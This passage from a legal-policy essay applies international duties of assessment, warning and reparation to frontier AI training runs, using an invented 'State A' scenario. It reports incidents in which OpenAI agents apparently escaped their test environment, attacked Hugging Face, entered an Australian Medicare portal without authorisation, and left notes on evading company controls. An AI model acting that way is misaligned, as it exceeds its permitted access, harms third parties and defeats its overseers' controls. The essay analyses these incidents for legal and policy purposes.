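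Neither text lists the events that should reopen an assessment. In the example run, the clearest candidate is an ability that the company did not forecast. Under State A's assessment, staff may not use the checkpoint if it completes more than 5 per cent of simulated attacks. Suppose the company forecast 1 per cent for day 60 and the checkpoint completes 4 per cent. Staff may still use it, but the forecasts for day 120 and for release are probably too low as well. State A should ask for new forecasts before post-training begins.

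A containment failure should also reopen the assessment, even if the model never leaves the company's network. Once the first of the three independent barriers described earlier has failed, the chance that all of them fail rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The failure also suggests that the company overestimated the other barriers.

Warning signs can appear well before a serious incident. Satter and colleagues report that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher traced suspicious activity on the site back to 13 May, 59 days before the intrusion. Researchers found no evidence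 that this activity led to a breach. OpenAI has said some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

An accident at one company can be a reason to reassess another company's run, particularly if both use the same isolation software. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' work and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

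State A does not have to stop the whole run each time new evidence appears. It can order the company to disconnect the model from other systems and suspend staff access while pre-training continues, and then revise only the parts of the assessment that the evidence affects.

### The duty to warn

An emergency warning differs from the notice State A sends months before a run because the recipient may have only hours to act. *Corfu Channel* is the oldest authority. On 22 October 1946, Albanian lookouts reported British warships approaching mined waters. Almost two hours passed before the first ship struck a mine. The International Court of Justice held that Albania could and should have used that time to warn the ships. *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) emphasises that the obligation depended on Albania's knowledge of the danger.

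Article 17 of the 2001 Articles requires the state of origin to notify the affected state of an emergency without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to share the relevant information available, even if it does not yet fully understand what happened. Article 16 requires the state of origin to have contingency plans, prepared where appropriate with the affected state and international organisations. The Articles do not define an emergency, but the 1997 convention on international watercourses defines one as a sudden event that causes serious harm or poses an imminent threat of it. By that standard, a model attacking hospitals would be an emergency, but a model reading a few internal files probably would not.

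The most developed rules concern nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Governments adopted a convention on early notification that September. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report the accident's time, location and nature, and other data needed to assess the situation. Reports go to the agency and to affected states, directly or through the agency.

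The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the copy that Bulgaria's nuclear regulator (BNRA) publishes, requires a state to notify "forthwith" those states that "are or may be physically affected". A government therefore cannot wait for proof of harm abroad, though the convention sets no deadline in hours. The convention also lists the facilities it covers, including every nuclear reactor, so officials do not have to argue during an accident about whether it applies.

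No convention of this kind covers AI. The channel that the United States and China are developing would serve only those two countries. But the short list of facts would be easy to adapt. A warning about an escaped model could give the time of the escape, the data centre involved, the systems the model has attacked and an engineer's telephone number.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table compares the main dates with what a rule like Article 17 would require if it covered such an incident. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

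| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a duty to warn would require |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | No warning yet, because nobody at OpenAI or in the American government is known to have noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI tells the American government at once, and the American government warns Australia |
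| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | A message at least 29 days earlier, to an office with staff on duty day and night |
| 15 September | The agency that runs Medicare confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | The same steps in mid-August |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | Prompt warning through a contact point chosen in advance |
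| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing | No further warning, as the portal is already offline |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The United States would therefore have a good argument that the breach caused no significant harm and that customary law required no warning.

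The argument is weaker for the period after 12 August, because the flaw remained open for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. A warning is most useful against harm it can still prevent, which in Corfu Channel was everything that happened after the lookouts' report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Article 17 takes the same approach. Kwon also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff at the agency. OpenAI has since introduced live monitoring and alarms during training and told the New South Wales government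 about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC.

Australia was responsible for some of the delay. The agency saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. In the example run, State A could avoid similar delays by asking each exposed country for an emergency contact before day 0 and testing the contact with a practice message.

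### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack was much more serious and left much less time for a warning. According to Satter and colleagues, an agent that OpenAI was testing tried to leave its isolated environment around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI's staff found signs of the escape in their records on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies first spoke about it around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI said that Satter and colleagues' report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

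A warning on 9 July would have given Hugging Face about two days to prepare. When OpenAI made contact, the intrusion had been over for a week, so the warning could help only with repairs and protecting other targets. OpenAI could not have warned anyone earlier because it did not know its own agent was responsible. Better monitoring could have revealed this sooner, and the Medicare breach in June was another chance to discover the problem.

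The Straits Times report on the Australian hearing describes Hugging Face as a US technology firm, so a good part of the harm probably occurred in the same country as the test. The United States owed no international duty to warn its own company. But an agent that could attack one company over the internet could also attack systems abroad, and the Article 17 duty would cover that risk if it was serious enough. On the narrow reading of the Articles, the risk would also have to involve physical consequences.

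### When the company's knowledge becomes the state's

International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as those of the state, and there is no good reason to treat its knowledge differently. OpenAI's record of 12 August did not by itself mean that the American government knew about the Medicare breach. But when a government trains a model in its own laboratory, its staff's knowledge is the state's from the start.

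In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice refused to assume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they lay in its waters, but it allowed the United Kingdom to rely on circumstantial evidence because a victim state can rarely investigate on another state's territory. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, partly because Albania kept a close watch on that coast.

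In the example run, State A would clearly know of an escape once the company reported it to a ministry or the police. It would also know if its own inspectors at the company saw the alarm. Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, so American officials knew of an attack by then, though perhaps not its source. By 21 July they could have learned the source from OpenAI's announcement.

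If nobody told State A, the affected state would have to argue that State A ought to have known. Suppose the company discovers on day 75 that its checkpoint has attacked a foreign hospital, and tells officials on day 104. State A could not have sent a warning before day 104. But it could have required the company to report immediately, so for those 29 days it would be in breach of its duty to supervise private operators. If it then waited another week to send a warning, it would also breach the duty to warn.

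Because of this distinction, a government gains little by avoiding information. Officials who never inspect a company may never learn what would trigger the duty to warn, but the lack of inspection is itself evidence against them.

A state other than the state of origin may also discover the danger. The researcher who found the activity of 13 May lives in Germany, and a German agency could have found it too. Dasgupta and Gupta argue that a duty on such third states to warn of impending disasters is emerging as customary law and should be owed to all states. They concede that no comprehensive treaty imposes it and that states often share such information without being obliged to. Germany would therefore probably have had no legal duty to warn the United States, though it would have had good reasons to do so.

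### Incident-reporting rules in force

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers deaths or injuries from a stolen model or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Medicare breach would hardly qualify, and the Hugging Face attack might qualify only if it involved that kind of deception. The office may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not require anyone to inform a foreign government. New York's 72-hour reporting rule does not take effect until January 2027.

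The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July and the rule covered the test, its report on Hugging Face would have been due by 25 July. This system comes closest to warning other countries, because a report about a model trained in one member state could reach authorities in others, but it does not oblige the AI Office to warn countries outside the Union.

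These deadlines don't limit how long a company takes to discover an incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and a 15-day or five-day limit would have started only then.

Australia has no such rule yet. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they currently choose whether to notify and would welcome a rule, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the prime minister said that legislation planned for 2027 would require companies to report. The government's review is more cautious, with a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a specialist blog post. The recommendations set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations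 on Cyber Risks* (2026).

An Australian law of this kind could bring warnings straight from foreign companies, which would be faster than waiting for their governments. The state of origin would still have its own duty to warn, since Uruguay could not rely on what the mill companies had told the river commission. State A could provide fast warnings and meet its own duty by requiring live monitoring, making the company report a suspected escape to State A and to any known victim within 24 hours, and then warning the other exposed countries itself.

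## What follows when a state skips the procedure

Suppose State A lets the company start the example run on day 0 without assessing it or notifying anyone. If the duties cover AI training, State A has committed a procedural breach and owes redress to the states it should have notified. The International Court of Justice has twice decided what a state owes for such a breach, and both times it gave the other state only a declaration that the law had been broken.

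### The remedies in the two judgments

A state that breaks an international obligation must end any continuing breach and make reparation for the injury through restitution, compensation or satisfaction. A court can also demand guarantees of non-repetition, which are promises not to commit the same breach again. The table shows how the International Court of Justice answered Argentina's requests in Pulp Mills (paragraphs 267 to 278) and Nicaragua's requests over Costa Rica's road (paragraphs 224 to 227 of the 2015 judgment).

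| Remedy | Pulp Mills, 2010 | The road, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: acknowledging the wrong | Yes. The declaration of breach was enough. | Yes. The declaration of breach was enough. |
| Cessation: ending a continuing breach | No. Uruguay's breaches were over. | No. The missing assessment was not affecting Nicaragua's rights and was unlikely to. |
| Restitution: restoring the earlier situation | No. Dismantling the mill did not suit a purely procedural breach. | No. Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. |
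| Compensation: paying for damage | No. Uruguay had breached no substantive obligation. | No. Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | No. The Court presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing. | No. For the same reason, the Court refused to forbid future projects without an assessment. |

A state that proves physical damage can obtain compensation. In the same 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua must compensate Costa Rica for material damage from the channels it had dug on Costa Rican land. In 2018 the Court awarded about $379,000 of the $6.7 million Costa Rica had claimed.

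### Why a procedural breach earns so little

In paragraph 275 of Pulp Mills, the Court reasoned that Uruguay could lawfully have built the same mill after the negotiations ended. Dismantling it would have left Argentina better off than if Uruguay had followed the procedure.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of dismantling a mill is deleting the model's weights. At the rental price assumed earlier, pre-training the model in the example run would cost $576 million. A court that followed Pulp Mills would not require State A to order deletion merely because it had skipped the assessment. If the company had published the weights, nobody could delete every copy, and restitution is not available when it is materially impossible.

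Argentina had argued that a court cannot separate procedure from substance when it decides on reparation, because the effects of a skipped procedure continue after the breach ends. It also reminded the Court that Uruguay had accepted the risk of having to dismantle the mills. Argentina wanted the Court to weigh the cost of restitution as of the date of its application, when the mill was at an early stage, while Uruguay wanted the date of the judgment, when the mill was operating. The Court did not need to choose. The choice would matter for a training run, because stopping on day 0 costs the company far less than deleting a finished model.

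In their 2010 dissent, Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma regarded compliance with the procedure as an essential indicator of whether a state had met its substantive obligations. They found it hard to accept that Uruguay's procedural failures had made no difference.

Critics can draw another argument from the 2015 case, in which Nicaragua lost on harm because it relied on modelling and estimates without enough measurements. Nobody had studied how vulnerable the river's fish were to sediment, for example. A proper assessment before construction might have recorded the state of the river, so Costa Rica's breach may have made the harm harder to prove, but the Court still required Nicaragua to prove it. This problem would be worse for a state affected by AI, since only the company and State A could have tested the model at each stage.

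Defenders of the Court can reply that a declaration has consequences for the losing government. The United Kingdom notified other countries about Sizewell C after the findings on Hinkley Point C, although it still denied any breach. Argentina and Uruguay agreed on joint scientific monitoring of their river in July 2010, three months after the judgment. A declaration can also help in later disputes. A state that repeated the breach would find it harder to rely on the presumption of good faith, and a neighbour harmed later could use the declaration as evidence of poor diligence. These benefits depend on the government caring about its reputation or expecting to be in court again. A government that believes it is winning a race for a decisive technology may think a declaration against it matters little by comparison.

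### Interim orders from The Hague

The Court can issue an interim order, which it calls an indication of provisional measures, before the harm occurs. To do so, it must find that it probably has jurisdiction and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable damage to the rights in dispute.

On 4 May 2006, the day it sued, Argentina asked for an order that Uruguay suspend the authorisations and building work for the mills. It warned that its procedural rights would otherwise become "purely theoretical". The International Court of Justice (2006) refused by fourteen votes to one. It found that pollution was not imminent, because the mills would not operate until August 2007 and June 2008. Nor was it convinced that a procedural breach would be impossible to remedy in the final judgment. Four years later, the remedy was a declaration. The strongest criticism of the two decisions together is that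 the Court refused to protect the procedure early because it expected a later remedy, which turned out to be very limited.

Uruguay then made its own request. Since 20 November 2006, Argentine protesters had been blocking the road to the Fray Bentos bridge, which normally carried 91 per cent of Uruguay's exports to Argentina. Uruguay accused the Argentine government of tolerating the blockade to force an end to construction. Argentina denied encouraging the protesters and said it was trying to persuade them to stop. In January 2007 the International Court of Justice refused this request too, because work on the mill was well advanced despite the blockades and Uruguay's rights under the river treaty were not at imminent risk. It repeated its earlier, non-binding call for both states to cooperate.

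### Orders to cooperate from the law of the sea tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more willing to order cooperation. In the MOX Plant case, 24 days after Ireland's request, it declined to stop the British plant from opening but ordered the two governments to cooperate. They had to start consultations at once, monitor the risks and report to the tribunal within two weeks, according to its press release, *Order in the MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001).

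Malaysia obtained more in 2003, when it objected to Singapore's land reclamation in the Straits of Johor. ITLOS's *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003) unanimously required the two states to appoint independent experts to study the effects within a year. It also barred Singapore from working in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. The tribunal relied partly on Singapore's promise not to build a stone wall around one area, an irreversible step, before the experts had finished.

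In *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasised that the tribunal had not ordered the works to stop and that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study. Both points are true, but the order made the study binding and set a deadline. The two governments settled their dispute over the works in April 2005.

An order like this would suit AI well. A court could let pre-training continue but require independent experts to test the checkpoint. It could also forbid the company to publish the weights until the experts had reported, since publication is the clearest irreversible step. The Court's 2006 reasoning gives an affected state a better chance of pausing staff use or release than of pausing pre-training, because the judges distinguished building a mill from operating it.

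The tribunal had powers that may not be available in a dispute over AI. The law of the sea convention lets it act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to protect the parties' rights. A state that feared cyberattacks on its hospitals would have to connect the training run to the sea, perhaps through the data centre's cooling water, and an order on that basis would probably not cover the model's hacking skills.

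Interim orders also rely on the state they bind to obey them. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua had broken an order of March 2011 by digging two more channels. The Court declared the breach but, by twelve votes to four, declined to order Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica's legal costs.

### Whether the United States and China accept jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. To show consent, Argentina relied on a clause in the river treaty. Costa Rica and Nicaragua relied on the Pact of Bogotá, a regional treaty on settling disputes, and on their general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance. About 75 states have made such declarations, often with exceptions.

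The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are not among them. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for armed rebels. It signed the Pact of Bogotá but never ratified it. In 1972 the People's Republic of China rejected the declaration the previous Chinese government made in 1946, and has not made one of its own. Either government could agree to a particular case, but a government that has hidden a training run is unlikely to do so.

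The United States has not joined the law of the sea convention, which provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes. China has joined but rejected the award in the South China Sea arbitration. The United Kingdom has accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but its declaration requires six months' written notice of a claim, which is longer than the 120 days of pre-training in the example run.

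A judgment against a powerful state would be hard to enforce. The United Nations Security Council may act if a state ignores a judgment, but any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment in Nicaragua's case.

States could instead ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as they did on climate change. The request would not need consent from the United States or China. The opinion would come too late to affect a particular run and would not bind anyone, but it could settle whether the duties cover AI training.

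### Who may sue for a duty owed to all states

If State A had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, one of the 40 exposed countries could claim a right to an assessment, notice and consultation. Nicaragua won its claim about the missing assessment without proving harm, so the claimant would only have to show that the run carried a risk when it began.

A country with no special exposure would have to argue that the duty breached is owed to all states, or *erga omnes*. The International Court of Justice described duties to protect global commons, such as the atmosphere and the high seas, this way in its 2025 climate opinion. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), any state may therefore invoke responsibility for a breach of them. An uninjured state can ask for the breach to end and for guarantees of non-repetition but cannot claim reparation for itself, according to *ICJ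 issues landmark opinion on climate change*, a law firm's summary republished on Mondaq.

Those are two of the remedies the Court refused in both earlier cases. Cessation would still be useful if the state sued during the run, while the assessment was still missing. After the run, a distant state would probably get a declaration at most.

It is also uncertain whether a duty about AI is owed to all states, because hospitals and water utilities belong to particular countries and are not a global commons. The argument that it is owed to all is stronger for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because every state has an interest in preventing one. Even if a duty is owed to all states, the Court still needs the defendant's consent to hear a case, as it has held since its 1995 judgment on East Timor.

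State A could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a company trained the model, because a state must regulate private operators. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by a network of environmental lawyers, explains that the 2025 opinion applied this duty to private emitters.

### Runs that end before a hearing

The table applies the speed of earlier proceedings to the example run, on the generous assumption that an affected state makes its request on day 0.

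| Decision | Days after the request | Progress of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| MOX Plant interim order | 24 | 20% of pre-training |
| Land Reclamation interim order | 33 | 28% of pre-training |
| Pulp Mills interim order, 2006 | 70 | 58% of pre-training, staff using the model for ten days |
| Interim order on Nicaragua's channels, 2011 | 110 | 92% of pre-training |
| Pulp Mills judgment, 2010 | 1,447 | Customers using the model for more than three years |

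The International Court of Justice can move faster in an emergency. In 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the Court issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him anyway. Two years later the Court held that its interim orders are binding. LaGrand's execution date was public, however, and nobody doubted that his death would be irreparable. A state complaining about a training run would have to convince the judges that the danger was real, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

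### Countermeasures

An affected state that cannot sue might put pressure on State A directly. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling talks or refusing to buy the company's products. A countermeasure goes further, because the injured state suspends one of its own obligations to State A, such as one under a data transfer or trade agreement, to make State A comply.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on prevention, set the conditions for countermeasures. The injured state must first ask State A to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

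Proportionality is a serious obstacle to countermeasures when the only injury is a missing assessment. In Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's abandonment of the dam project by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water on their shared border. The Court held this disproportionate and therefore unlawful. Suspending a whole trade agreement over a training run that had harmed nobody would probably fail the same test, though suspending a narrow agreement on AI research would have a better chance.

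The state taking the countermeasure also acts at its own risk. If a court later decided that the customary duties don't cover AI training, State A would have committed no breach and the countermeasure would itself be unlawful. Lawful pressure is safer. For example, a country that makes essential equipment for AI chips could refuse to export it to State A, if no trade agreement prevented this. That country could have more influence over State A than 40 countries with exposed hospitals.

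Pressure may also fail to stop a project. Argentina told the Court in December 2006 that the Botnia mill was 70 per cent complete despite the roadblocks.

### Domestic courts

Another country's courts could not normally hear a claim against State A over how it regulates its companies, because states are generally immune from each other's courts for acts of government. State A's own courts are a more realistic choice. An Taisce, an Irish charity, lost its case over the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, but English judges did examine the government's decision. In Germany, the constitution gives general rules of international law precedence over ordinary statutes, so a claimant could at least rely on customary law in argument. In many other countries, the claimant would need a domestic law that required the assessment.

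Domestic courts can act within days, and an injunction from State A's courts would bind the company directly. But judges may be reluctant to overrule their government on a matter of national security, and a foreign hospital may have no right to bring the case.

Victims could also sue the company, which has no state immunity, in their own country or the company's. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it would have raised difficult questions about which court had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies involved make fault and causation especially hard to prove.

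One possible answer is the American system for nuclear accidents, which Tran uses as a model. Under a 1957 law, reactor operators were strictly liable and had to buy private insurance, and the federal government covered losses above a limit. Under a similar scheme, victims of an AI accident could receive money without proving negligence. Tran notes an important objection, that taxpayers might end up paying for the losses of companies that keep the profits. A compensation fund would not by itself make State A assess a run or warn anyone.

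### State A and the example run

In this invented example, State D has 75 of the 3,000 vulnerable hospitals and water utilities. State D and State A have both accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. On day 30, State D's analysts notice the 140-megawatt load at the company's site and ask State A for an explanation. State A does not reply. On day 60, State D sues and requests an interim order.

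If the Court moved as quickly as it did in the 2006 proceedings, its order would come on day 130, when pre-training would be over and the weights would be in State B. The Court would be unlikely to require State A to have the model deleted. If State D could show an urgent risk to its hospitals, it would have a reasonable chance of obtaining an order to exchange information, and perhaps a delay to the release planned for day 300.

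The judgment would come around day 1,500, and the company might have trained several newer models by then. If nothing had gone wrong, State D's best realistic result would be a declaration that State A should have assessed the run, and even that would require the judges to extend the duty to this kind of danger. The Court would probably refuse to order assessments of later runs, presuming that State A would obey the law in future.

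If criminals had used the model to shut down one of State D's hospitals, State D could ask State A for compensation. It would have to show that State A had failed to take reasonable care, and the missing assessment would be good evidence of that. It would also have to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury, in the words of the law firm's summary on Mondaq. On the invented figures in State A's assessment, criminals would succeed in four attacks a year without the model and ten with it, so there would be a 60 per cent chance that any one successful attack would have failed or not happened without the model. A court might not find that certain enough, unless State D had records showing how the attackers used the model.

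State A can still reduce its exposure after day 0. Costa Rica's late studies did not cure its breach, but the Court noted the work Costa Rica had begun to limit the damage and expected it to continue. If State A assessed the remaining stages by day 60, it would still be in breach for the first half of pre-training. But it could notify State D before staff began using the checkpoint, and the two governments would have 240 days to agree on precautions before the release.
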